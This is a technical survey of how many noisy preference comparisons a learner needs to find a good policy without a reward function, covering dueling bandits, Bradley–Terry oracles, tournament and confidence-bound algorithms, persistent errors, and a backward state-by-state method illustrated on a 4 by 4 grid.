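# How many preference comparisons it takes to learn a good policy without a reward function

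## The task, the oracle and what is counted

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act over a series of steps from judgements that one option is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a number after each action, called the reward, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the preference-based version, the program instead shows two options to an expert and receives a single bit indicating which is better. The expert may be a person or a simulated stand-in, and is usually called a preference oracle. The number of comparisons the program needs before it acts well depends on the size and structure of the task, what the two options are, and how often the oracle's answers are wrong.

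The one-step version of the problem came first. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studies a learner that must find the best of K fixed options using only the noisy results of duels between pairs. ("Bandit", after the slot machine, is the field's word for a repeated choice with no sequence of states.) The paper's main example is a search engine. A user cannot put a number on a page of results, but if the engine interleaves results from two ranking methods, her clicks show which one she prefers. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) treats a companion version in which the options vary continuously.

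Work on tasks with many steps followed soon after. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrated its behaviour and an expert ranked each demonstration against others. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) supplied a formal framework. *APRIL* (Akrour and colleagues, 2012) reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two standard test problems, driving a car up a hill and treating cancer. Its method uses the rankings to estimate each policy's return, so the figure may not apply to a learner that makes no such estimate. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020), Xu, Wang and colleagues proved what they believed to be the first limit on the number of comparisons needed for a general task. The one earlier guarantee they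 knew of held only as the amount of data grew without limit.

### The task

A finite sequential task has a set of S states, a set of A actions and a horizon H, the number of decisions in one run. Transition probabilities say how likely each next state is after a given action in a given state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that one run produces. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. (Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which a short task with a fixed end does not need.)

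The running example is a 4 by 4 grid. The learner starts in the top-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right cell, and each move reliably takes it one cell right or one cell down. Every route takes 6 moves, 3 right and 3 down, which can be ordered in 20 ways. The learner has a choice in only 9 of the 16 cells, because it can only move right in the bottom row and only down in the right-hand column, and the run ends in the bottom-right cell. Each cell holds a hidden number of points, which the learner collects on entering, and no two routes have the same total, so one move is strictly better than the other in each of the 9 cells. A policy fixes a move in each of these cells, which makes 2⁹ = 512 policies. From the start they trace only 20 routes, because a policy's moves in cells the learner never enters don't affect the route.

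Two kinds of value do most of the work in what follows. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the learner follows π. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return if the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V^π(s′)

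Here r is the immediate reward, T is the probability of landing in s′, and the sum runs over all next states. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Standard tasks always have an optimal policy that involves no randomness. V⋆ and Q⋆ are the values under an optimal policy.

Suppose that in one cell of the grid, moving right earns 3 points immediately and 1 more with the best continuation, while moving down earns 1 point immediately and 5 more with the best continuation. Then Q⋆ is 4 for right and 6 for down. Down is the optimal action, and the action gap Δ, the difference in Q⋆ between the best and second-best actions, is 2.

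### Learning without a reward function

In the grid, learning without an explicit reward function means that the learner never sees the points and never estimates them. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) groups methods by what they learn from the answers. Some adjust a policy directly. Others learn to predict which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given state, without scoring either action. The rest fit a numerical utility and then maximise it. These are the reward models used here for comparison.

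Most of the theory still assumes that a reward exists and that only the oracle has access to it. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the learner never observes the reward, but the reward defines which policy is best and how far any other falls short. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train neural-network policies without a reward model but still derive the oracle's answers from a hidden reward. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) also assumes that its one-bit answers depend on hidden cumulative reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every action does not change any comparison between runs of equal length, so the answers cannot determine absolute values. Xu and colleagues point out that this is why standard algorithms that store and update such values do not carry over to this setting.

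Fürnkranz and colleagues assume only that a user can say, of some pairs of trajectories, that one is at least as good as the other. They do so partly because reward numbers can be arbitrary. An earlier study of cancer treatment, for example, had assigned −60 to the death of the patient. Their framework also lets two trajectories be incomparable, as when one does better on one goal and worse on another. There may then be no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy dominates. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) drops a different assumption and lets preferences between actions vary inconsistently from state to state and over time. These settings are arguably closer to how people judge, but "within ε of the best" has no obvious meaning in them, and most of the bounds on the number of questions come from work that assumes a hidden reward.

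### What the oracle can compare

The simplest question is which of two actions is better in one state, such as moving right or down from a given cell. The grid has 9 such questions. Wirth and colleagues consider them demanding for the expert, who has to know where each action leads in the long run, and easy for the learner, which only has to take the preferred action in each state. Taking the preferred action works only if the expert looks ahead. In the cell described above, an oracle that considered only the next step would prefer right, for 3 points, to down, for 1, and would be wrong. Short-term answers are also hard to combine, since a preference in one state doesn't show how much to give up there for the sake of another state.

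An oracle can also compare two states and say which cell it would rather be in. The survey defines preferring one state to another as meaning that some action in the first is better than every action in the second. To turn these answers into a policy, the learner has to know which state each action leads to. In the grid, turning them into a policy is trivial, provided the oracle counts the points for entering a cell as part of that cell's worth.

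Comparisons of whole trajectories are the most common kind. The grid's 20 routes form 190 pairs. Wirth and colleagues think these comparisons are the easiest for the expert, who can look at how each run turned out. But they make learning harder, because when two routes split early, the learner can't tell from a single bit which moves made the difference. Assmus and colleagues also note that drives lasting hours are hard for anyone to compare, so they ask about short segments instead. These segments may begin in different states, and the 2017 survey reported no algorithm that could handle this.

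Finally, the oracle can compare two policies. The robot demonstrations of 2011 were an early case, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a version in which the expert sees a set of runs from each of two agents and says whose behaviour is better. When nothing is random, as in the grid, one run shows everything a policy does from the start, so comparing two policies is the same as comparing two routes. Otherwise, one run is only a sample of the policy's behaviour. The survey also notes that methods that rank policies through sampled runs need a great many answers, because every new pair of policies requires fresh ones.

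In theory, these forms overlap. Wirth and colleagues show that a preference between actions can be written as a preference between one-step trajectories. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* objects that the state-by-state and whole-trajectory formulations use different feedback and do not reduce directly to each other. For counting comparisons, the objection seems right to us in practice. Even when both kinds of preference are written in the same notation, a learner that receives one bit about a whole run has less information about any particular move than one that can ask about that move.

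### Outcomes and prospects

Two oracles can disagree about the same pair of options without either being wrong, because one judges what happened and the other judges what was likely to happen. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to this difference in chess, where annotators rate moves, from "blunder" to "excellent move", and separately rate positions, from a decisive advantage for one side to a decisive advantage for the other. A very good move may still leave a poor position if it only staves off immediate defeat, and a player who misses a checkmate has made a bad move but may still have a good position.

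Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, put the distinction into formulas. An oracle that judges outcomes adds up the rewards in the segment that it sees, a sum they call the partial return. An oracle that judges decisions adds up the regret of each action,

regret = Σ [V⋆(sₜ) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ)]

which is zero for optimal play and positive otherwise. In the grid cell above, moving right has a regret of 2 and moving down a regret of 0. A winning lottery ticket separates the two oracles cleanly, since the outcome is excellent and the purchase was still a poor decision. So does a pair of short clips in which one car speeds towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit and another escapes the wall with a scrape. The first has lost no points so far, and partial return favours it. When both trajectories start in the same state, run to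 the end and involve no luck, the two criteria agree. Whole routes through the grid meet all of these conditions. Partial routes do not.

Judging prospects requires an assumption about what happens after the part that the oracle sees, and papers differ in what they assume. The regret formula assumes optimal play. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) has the expert compare actions by the return expected under the expert's own policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues run the learner's current policy forward from each action and compare the results. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) sums the rewards so far and a value that the human attaches to the final state. The assumption can change which action the oracle prefers. Suppose that an expert plays badly after the move down in our cell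 and would collect 2 further points instead of 5. For that expert, down is worth 3 and right is worth 4, so an expert who answers truthfully prefers right.

People appear to do some of both. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a deterministic grid-world task and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experimenters can influence which criterion people use. Showing subjects the quantity a criterion relies on, or training them to apply that criterion, brought their answers close to it. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some settings. When trained subjects moved to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the criteria, possibly because of fatigue. Interpreting a count of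 human answers therefore requires knowing which question people thought they were answering.

### How often the oracle errs

Experts contradict themselves, and more often when the options are close. The usual description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) stand for the quality of the two options, then

P(oracle prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Let u be the value of an action. In our cell, down is worth 6 and right is worth 4, so the oracle picks down with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. If the values differed by only 0.1, the probability would be about 0.52. Yue and colleagues write the same model as a ratio, μ(A) / (μ(A) + μ(B)), where μ is e raised to the power u.

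In this formula, u can be partial return, negative regret or the value of an action, and each choice gives a different oracle. Multiplying all the points in the grid by ten makes the same oracle pick down almost every time, so under this model the scale of the hidden reward also determines how reliable the expert is.

Bradley–Terry is one choice of link function, the rule that turns a difference in quality into a probability. Sekhari and colleagues allow other links, but require that the probabilities of preferring A and of preferring B add up to one. A simple alternative is the straight line (1 + d) / 2 for differences d between −1 and 1. Xu and colleagues assume less. They require only that a run of the better policy beat a run of the worse one with a probability that exceeds one half by at least a fixed multiple of the difference in value. In all these models, the better option wins more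 than half the time, so repeating a question eventually reveals which option is better. An expert with a settled misconception about one cell fits none of these models, because they would give the same wrong answer however often the learner asked.

### What is counted

With noisy answers no learner can promise the best policy for certain, so the standard target has two tolerances. The learner must return a policy π̂ such that

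V⋆(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

where s₀ is the starting state. If the best route in the grid earns 12 points and the runner-up 11.5, then ε = 1 accepts either and ε = 0.2 accepts only the best. A δ of 0.05 means that, over many repetitions of the whole learning process, at most one in twenty should end with a policy outside the tolerance. Xu and colleagues scale the hidden reward so that the optimal value lies between 0 and 1, which makes an ε of 0.1 a tenth of the scale. Some authors, Sekhari and colleagues among them, instead add up the learner's shortfall over all the runs it makes while learning, a total known as cumulative regret. A bound on that total is a different promise from a bound on the final policy.

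Queries, steps and expert labels are counted separately. Query complexity is the number of questions to the expert, and step complexity is the number of actions taken in the environment. Expert labels have their own count because the expert names the right action for a state instead of choosing between two options.

The number of steps needed for a single comparison depends on where runs can start and what the oracle can judge. The last cell of the grid with a real choice is diagonally next to the goal. If the oracle compares the two moves there by their results, the learner has to finish the run both ways. This takes 4 steps in a simulator that can start in any cell (2 per run), and 12 steps if every run must begin in the top-left corner (6 per run). If the oracle can judge the moves from a picture of the grid, the comparison takes no steps.

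Xu and colleagues count comparisons and environment steps separately because comparisons come from human workers and often cost more than exploring the environment. Sekhari and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, trained it on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, far less than the internet-scale text behind its base model. They add that constant questions overburden the experts in robotics, and that most earlier work on preferences in multi-step tasks sought a good policy without trying to limit the number of questions. A method that uses thousands of extra steps to avoid one comparison may be worthwhile where steps need almost no resources, as in a simulator, but it is much less so if every step wears out a robot or treats a patient.

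## Finding the best action in one state from noisy comparisons

The smallest version of the problem has one state and A actions, and the learner can ask only which of two actions is better. This is the dueling-bandit problem of Yue and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues describe as the one-state case of preference-based reinforcement learning. Each cell of the grid has at most two actions, and therefore at most one pair to compare, so some examples below use a state with 16 actions to show how the number of comparisons grows with A.

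Suppose the oracle never errs and its preferences are transitive, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Then A − 1 comparisons are enough to find the best of A actions, or 15 comparisons for 16 actions. The learner compares the first two actions, keeps the winner as champion, and compares the current champion with each remaining action in turn. Each eliminated action lost either to the final champion or to an earlier one, so by transitivity the final champion beats them all. No method can use fewer comparisons, because each comparison produces one loser and A − 1 actions have to lose before only one candidate is left. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the procedure still ends with a champion, but which one depends on the order of the list.

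### Settling one pair

Now let each answer be right with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. The learner asks the same question n times and goes with the majority. On average a fraction 1/2 + γ of the answers is right, so the majority can be wrong only if the observed fraction falls short of its average by γ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

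P(majority wrong) ≤ e^(−2nγ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of repetitions that settles one pair:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

The table shows what this means for δ = 0.01.

| Chance that an answer is right | Repetitions from the formula | Fewest repetitions that suffice | Average with early stopping (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 37 | 19 | 10 |
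| 60% | 231 | 133 | 60 |

The third column comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its values are lower because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, and that bound is loose when the oracle is accurate.

The last column shows results without a fixed number of repetitions. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for reading one noisy bit, which here is the answer to "is a better than b?" The learner starts with a 50% belief in each answer, updates it by Bayes' rule after every reply, and stops once its belief in either answer reaches 1 − δ. This happens when one action leads by 3 answers at 90% accuracy, by 5 at 75% and by 12 at 60%. The procedure takes far fewer comparisons than a fixed number of repetitions, but the learner has to know the oracle's accuracy beforehand.

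In practice, the oracle's accuracy depends on the gap between the actions' values. In the grid cell from the previous section, where down is worth 6 and right is worth 4, a Bradley–Terry oracle correctly picks down 88% of the time, and the formula gives 16 repetitions. If the values differed by only 0.1, it would give about 3,700. For small gaps Δ, this oracle's margin γ is about Δ/4, so the count is close to 8 ln(1/δ)/Δ² and quadruples when the gap halves.

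The square arises because the signal and the noise grow at different rates. After n answers, the better action leads by 2γn on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by about √n. The average lead is larger than the noise only when 2γn > √n, or n > 1/(4γ²).

A cleverer rule for reading the answers can't avoid this. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the average evidence in one answer, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of replies, is

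D = (1 − 2p) · ln((1 − p)/p)

The first factor equals 2γ, because the fraction of answers that are right exceeds the fraction that are wrong by that amount. The second is about 4γ when γ is small, because each answer is then weak evidence. Their product is about 8γ², so the number of answers needed to collect a fixed amount of evidence is proportional to 1/γ².

### From one pair to sixteen actions

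With 16 actions, the learner can run the champion procedure and decide each of its 15 comparisons by majority vote. If each vote had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong vote could approach 15%. The usual remedy is to limit each vote's chance of error to δ/15. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) applies this remedy to a method with N comparisons, repeating each one ln(N/δ)/(2γ²) times. At 75% accuracy and δ = 0.01, this comes to 59 repetitions per pair and 885 comparisons in total. With early stopping, the average is at most 14 per pair and 210 in total.

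The extra factor that grows with the logarithm of A is unnecessary. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) showed in *Computing with Noisy Information* that order A log(1/δ) comparisons suffice when every answer is right with at least a fixed probability above one half. One of their methods is a knockout tournament in which each pair of actions is compared once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on, with the winner of each series advancing. Because the long series come when few actions are left, 16 actions need only 8 + 12 + 10 + 7 = 37 comparisons, and any A actions need fewer than 3A. The best action's risk of elimination falls so quickly from round to round that its total risk stays below a fixed limit, however many actions there are. Multiplying the length of every series by a constant times log(1/δ) reduces this total risk to δ.

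Ranking all the actions does need the extra factor, because Feige and colleagues proved that it requires order A log(A/δ) comparisons. A learner that needs only the best action should therefore not rank them all.

They also proved a lower limit of order A log(1/δ) for finding the best action, and Zhu and colleagues later determined the constant. The proof takes two cases with different best actions that produce nearly the same answers. A learner can tell them apart only by collecting enough evidence about the action that changed, and any of the A actions could be that one. The result is that, in the worst case, the expected number of comparisons is at least

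A · ln(1/(4δ)) / D

An algorithm in the same paper needs A ln(1/δ)/D comparisons on average, up to a factor that tends to 1 as δ shrinks. For 16 actions at 75% accuracy and δ = 0.01, the lower limit is 94 comparisons. The simple champion procedure with early stopping takes 210, which is within a factor of about 2.3 of the best possible, so there is little left to gain for a small state. For finding the k-th best item, researchers still know the count only up to a constant factor, according to *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025).

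### Near-ties and the knockout tournament

All these counts assume that the oracle is equally reliable on every pair, or at least never less reliable than some known level. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) contrasts this "bounded error" model with a "smooth" one, such as Bradley–Terry, where the oracle's answer is almost random when two actions are nearly tied. Under the smooth model, a learner that must find the single best action may have to use almost all its comparisons on two actions that hardly differ.

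The solution is to accept a near-best action. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) look for an action that beats the best one with probability at least 1/2 − ε. Here ε is a margin in the probability of winning, whereas in the previous section it was a shortfall in return. The link function converts one into the other. For a Bradley–Terry oracle and a small ε, such an action is worth at most about 4ε less than the best.

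Their algorithm, KNOCKOUT, works as follows:

1. It pairs the remaining actions at random.
2. It compares each pair repeatedly, keeping a running fraction of wins and a margin of error around it. It stops when the winner is clear or when the pair has used up its budget of ln(2/δᵢ)/(2εᵢ²) comparisons, where εᵢ and δᵢ are the tolerances for round i.
3. It sends the winners to the next round, with tighter tolerances, and repeats until one action remains.

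The tolerance εᵢ shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/3) each round, from a starting value chosen so that all the rounds together lose at most ε. The allowed error probability δᵢ halves each round. The number of comparisons per pair therefore grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, while the number of pairs halves. The number of comparisons per round shrinks geometrically in the long run, and the total over all rounds is of order A log(1/δ)/ε². Falahatgar and colleagues infer from the bound of Feige and colleagues that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

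The argument needs two assumptions about any three actions a, b and c, ranked in that order. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least as often as a beats b and b beats c. The stochastic triangle inequality requires a's margin over c to be no more than the sum of the other two margins. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 65% of the time, then a must beat c between 65% and 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the figure is about 74%. If the best action loses to a near-equal, transitivity guarantees that the best surviving action is at least as close to the best action as that near-equal is. The triangle inequality then bounds the total loss by the sum of the small losses in each round. A relaxed form of transitivity also works, but with a larger constant. Xu and colleagues cite a later algorithm, OPT-Maximize, that needs the same order of comparisons under strong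 stochastic transitivity. Like KNOCKOUT, it requires ε to be set before it starts.

KNOCKOUT can need many comparisons even though its order of growth is optimal. For 16 actions with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, its budgets add up to about 188,000 comparisons, though the actual total can be far lower because clear pairs stop early. If the oracle is known to be right at least 60% of the time on every pair, 15 majority votes are enough to find the best action, using 5,505 comparisons in total. Most of the difference comes from allowing for near-ties and from constants that the theory ignores.

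### When the actions have no consistent order

Transitivity can fail in real data. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, examined 64 methods of ranking search results and drew subsets of every size from them. At every size, more than 97% of the subsets had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The share with a consistent overall order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because some ranking methods beat each other in cycles. Such cycles cannot occur if preferences follow from a hidden value for each action through a single increasing link function, but they can still occur when the comparisons are between single runs whose outcomes depend on luck.

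Their algorithm, RUCB, needs only a Condorcet winner. It keeps a table of wins and, for every ordered pair, an optimistic estimate of the probability that action i beats action j:

uᵢⱼ = (share of comparisons with j that i won) + √(α ln t / nᵢⱼ)

Here t is the number of the current comparison, nᵢⱼ is the number of times the pair has met, and α is a setting above 1/2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the pair meets more often. Pairs that have never met get an estimate of 2, which is above any possible probability, and every action gets exactly 1/2 against itself. For each new comparison, RUCB takes these steps:

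1. It lists the actions whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every rival. These could still be the winner.
2. It picks one of them at random as the champion. If the list is empty, it picks any action.
3. It chooses as challenger the action with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the champion.
4. It compares the two and updates the table.

Suppose that after 100 comparisons, with α = 0.51, action a has won 32 of 40 against b and 18 of 30 against c, while c has won 18 of 30 against b. The optimistic estimate for b against a is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44, so b can't be champion, but a and c still can. If the draw makes a the champion, the optimistic estimate for c against a is 0.40 + 0.28 = 0.68, and c becomes the challenger. The next comparison is then between a and c, and b is left out for now because it has clearly lost to a.

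RUCB has no rule for stopping once it is confident. It runs for a number of comparisons set by the user, or indefinitely, and returns the action with a winning record against the most others. When every rival's optimistic estimate against the champion falls below 1/2, the algorithm compares the champion with itself, which yields no information. Frequent self-comparisons suggest that the search has converged, but the bonus grows with ln t, so the algorithm keeps rechecking old rivals. A user who wants a guarantee can add a test that ends the search when one action's pessimistic estimate exceeds 1/2 against every other action, provided that the margins are wide enough to hold simultaneously at all times.

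In simulations based on search data, with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB reached higher accuracy than the best earlier method in roughly a fifth of the comparisons. The theory behind it is weaker than the experiments suggest. Its guarantee takes effect only after C comparisons, where

C = ((4α − 1)A² / ((2α − 1)δ))^(1/(2α − 1))

For 16 actions and δ = 0.01, C is 76,800 at α = 1. At α = 0.51, which the experiments used, C is more than 10³⁰⁰, so the good results at that setting are purely empirical.

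### Bounds from 2026

RUCB's successors do stop by themselves, and their counts depend on how clearly each action loses. If γᵢ is the best action's margin over action i, earlier work had reached order

log(1/δ) · Σ 1/γᵢ²

with the sum over all the inferior actions. Clear losers cost little. If the best of 16 actions beats one rival 60% of the time and the other 14 rivals 90% of the time, the sum is about 188. Treating every rival as if it were as close as the hardest one would give 1,500.

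Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, improved on this by also using comparisons between inferior actions. The learner can rule out an action by showing that it loses to at least one other action. Suppose an action loses to the winner 49 to 51 but loses to some third action 10 to 90. Showing that it loses to the third action takes about 1,600 times fewer comparisons than showing that it loses to the winner. The learner must first find that third action, which takes many comparisons if few actions beat the first one so clearly. The new bound is the number of comparisons needed under the best trade-off between searching for such defeats and confirming them, and Saad and colleagues prove that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

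Their algorithm scores each remaining action by its results against a strong opponent and against a sample of the others, and discards the lowest-scoring eighth in each round. If its final check fails, it doubles its budget and starts again. In simulations with 100 to 900 actions, it needed fewer comparisons than two earlier methods, and the number it needed grew most slowly as actions were added. With 64 actions, one of the earlier methods was sometimes competitive.

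The new bound helps when preferences don't follow a single scale of value, but not when they come from a hidden reward. Under strong stochastic transitivity, no opponent beats an action more clearly than the best action does. Saad and colleagues confirm that the older sum is already optimal in that case.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Everything so far, including the results of Feige and colleagues, assumes that errors are independent across repetitions of a comparison. Those results do not cover an expert who has a settled misconception about a pair of actions. Asking that expert a hundred times gives no more information than asking once. Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021) note in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* that real errors often persist when someone repeats the question, and sometimes become more frequent.

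Persistent errors also make the learner overconfident. With the accuracy set to 90%, the early-stopping rule described above stops after three identical answers, when the learner is more than 99.8% sure which action is better. If the expert was just repeating its first answer, the probability that the answer is right is still 90%. With only two actions, as in a grid cell, the learner has no other comparison to check the answer against. The chance that such an expert is right about all 9 cells with a real choice is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, however many questions the learner asks.

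More actions help only to a degree if asking the oracle about the same pair again always returns the same answer. Suppose the oracle errs on each pair with the same probability p. If the best and second-best actions swapped places, both would still beat every other action just as reliably, so comparisons with other actions can't show which of the two is best. The only useful evidence is the oracle's single answer about that pair, which is wrong with probability p. No method can therefore guarantee an error probability below p when it names the best action. If errors were independent each time, the learner could ask about that pair again.

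Although no learner can recover the true order exactly, Braverman and Mossel (2007) showed in *Noisy sorting without resampling* that the most likely order given all the answers is close to it when the number of items is large. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm that puts every one of n items within order log n places of its true rank when each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below 1/4. They also proved that no algorithm can reliably do better. Their algorithm takes order n log n time, about as long as sorting without errors. When errors are independent, a similar amount of work is enough to find the exact order.

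For the narrower task of finding the best item, Addanki and colleagues guarantee one whose rank is of order log²(n/δ), and they cite a more complicated method that gets within order log n. These guarantees are useful for a catalogue of a million images, but not for a state with few actions. With 16 actions and δ = 0.01, ln²(n/δ) is about 54, more than three times the number of actions.

When errors are persistent, asking the same expert about a pair again adds no information, but asking a second expert does, to the extent that the two don't share the same misconceptions. Even the limited guarantees above assume that errors on different pairs are independent, and an expert with a consistent bias would also violate that assumption.

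## Learning a whole task state by state, from the last step backwards

A learner can split a task with many steps into one-state problems if it solves them in the right order. Xu and colleagues' Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) does this by running a separate duel between the actions in every state, starting with the states where only one decision remains. PPS can use any single-state dueling method, provided the oracle's preferences meet that method's assumptions. It also needs a simulator that can start a run in any state.

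### One duel in each state

The procedure has four steps:

1. In every state at the last step, run a duel between the actions and record the winner.
2. Move one step back. In each state there, test two actions by taking each of them once and then following the recorded choices to the end of the task.
3. Show the two runs to the oracle and pass the answer to the dueling method, which picks the next pair of actions to test. When it names a winner, record it.
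4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first state has a recorded action.

The two runs in each comparison start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any difference between them comes from that action or from luck. Both runs continue to the end of the task, so the oracle doesn't have to predict what happens later.

In the 4 by 4 grid, the start is cell (1,1) and the goal is cell (4,4), with the row number first. After four moves, the learner has a real choice only in (3,3). After three moves it has one only in (2,3) and (3,2), after two moves in three cells, after one move in two cells, and before the first move in the start cell. If the oracle never errs, the whole grid takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 comparisons.

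Suppose (2,4) holds 3 points, (3,3) holds 1, (3,4) holds 1, (4,3) holds 5 and the goal holds none. In (3,3), moving right earns 1 point and moving down earns 5, so the learner records down. In (2,3), moving right then earns 3 + 1 = 4 points and moving down earns 1 + 5 = 6, so the learner records down again. If the learner had started with (2,3) while its policy still moved right in (3,3), moving down would have earned only 1 + 1 = 2 points, and the learner would have recorded right, the worse move.

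### Why errors of ε/H add up to ε

With a noisy oracle, some duels will end with an action that is slightly worse than the best. To see how these losses combine, imagine a series of policies that are part optimal and part learned. The first follows the optimal policy for all H steps. The second follows it for H − 1 steps and uses the learned policy for the last one, and so on, until the final policy in the series uses the learned policy throughout. Any two neighbours in this series differ at a single step. Adding up the differences gives

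V⋆(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) = Σₕ E[ Q^π̂(sₕ, π⋆(sₕ)) − V^π̂(sₕ) ]

The sum runs over the H steps, and E is the average over the states that the optimal policy reaches at step h. The expression in brackets is the loss from taking the learned action instead of the optimal one in a single state, then following the learned policy. PPS has already run a duel in that state to find the best action given those later choices. If every duel returned an action within ε/H of the best one, each term is at most ε/H, and the H terms add up to at most ε. The number of states doesn't affect this bound, because a run passes through only one state at each step. In the grid, at most 5 of the 6 moves involve a choice, so a looser tolerance of ε/5 per cell is enough.

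The real loss can be smaller than this. Suppose the oracle errs in (3,3) and the learner records right, which loses 4 points there. In (2,3), the oracle then compares 4 points for right with 2 for down, and the learner records right. From (2,3) the learner now collects 4 points instead of 6, so it loses only 2 points, because the duel there already reflected the mistake in (3,3). In the formula, the term for (3,3) is 4 and the term for (2,3) is −2.

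Mistakes in cells off the best route don't affect a run from the start, because they can only lower the total of a route that was already worse. Only the 3 to 5 cells with a real choice on the best route have to be right. The learner doesn't know beforehand which these are, so PPS runs duels in all 9.

### From one duel to H²SA/ε² comparisons

A dueling method's tolerance is a margin in the probability of winning, but the argument above depends on a limit on the loss in value. Xu and colleagues assume that the better policy's margin is at least a constant C₀ times the difference in value. A duel with tolerance C₀ε/H therefore returns an action whose value is within ε/H of the best.

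Under strong stochastic transitivity, the method OPT-Maximize needs order A log(1/δ) comparisons divided by the square of its tolerance. PPS runs S duels and allows each an error probability of δ/S, so the total, with C₀ left out as a constant, is of order

S · A log(S/δ) · (H/ε)² = H²SA log(S/δ) / ε²

Each comparison takes at most 2H simulator steps, so the step complexity is of order H³SA log(S/δ)/ε². The constant C₀ can matter in practice. For a Bradley–Terry oracle in a deterministic task with returns between 0 and 1, C₀ is about 0.23, which multiplies the number of comparisons by about 19.

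The bound also assumes that returns are scaled to at most 1. If each of the H rewards could be as large as 1, returns could reach H. An error of ε would then correspond to ε/H on the scale used here, and the bound would become H⁴SA/ε². Xu and colleagues also assume that each state can occur at only one step, which is true of the grid because a cell's position fixes the number of moves made so far. If states can recur at different steps, the task must first be rewritten with a separate copy of each state for each step, which *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* describes as multiplying the number of states by H.

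In the worst case, any method needs at least order SA/ε² comparisons, a limit that Xu and colleagues carry over from ordinary reinforcement learning. A simple example is a task that sends the learner to one of S states at random and offers a single choice there. The learner has to solve most of these S choice problems to within about ε, and each takes order A/ε² comparisons. PPS exceeds the limit by a factor of H², ignoring logarithms. With S = 9, A = 2, H = 6 and ε = 0.1, the expression for the limit comes to 1,800 and the one for PPS to 64,800.

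### The grid with a noisy oracle

The 1/ε² in these bounds comes from oracles that become less reliable as the options get closer in value. If the oracle is right with the same probability on every pair, the number of points in each cell doesn't matter. Xu and colleagues show that such an oracle satisfies their assumption when the task involves no randomness.

To be 99% sure of getting all 9 cells right, the learner can allow each cell an error probability of δ/9, with δ = 0.01. It then repeats each comparison ln(9/δ)/(2γ²) times, where 1/2 + γ is the oracle's accuracy.

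| Chance that an answer is right | Repetitions per cell | Total for 9 cells | Average total with early stopping (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 22 | 198 | 45 |
| 75% | 55 | 495 | 126 |
| 60% | 341 | 3,069 | 765 |

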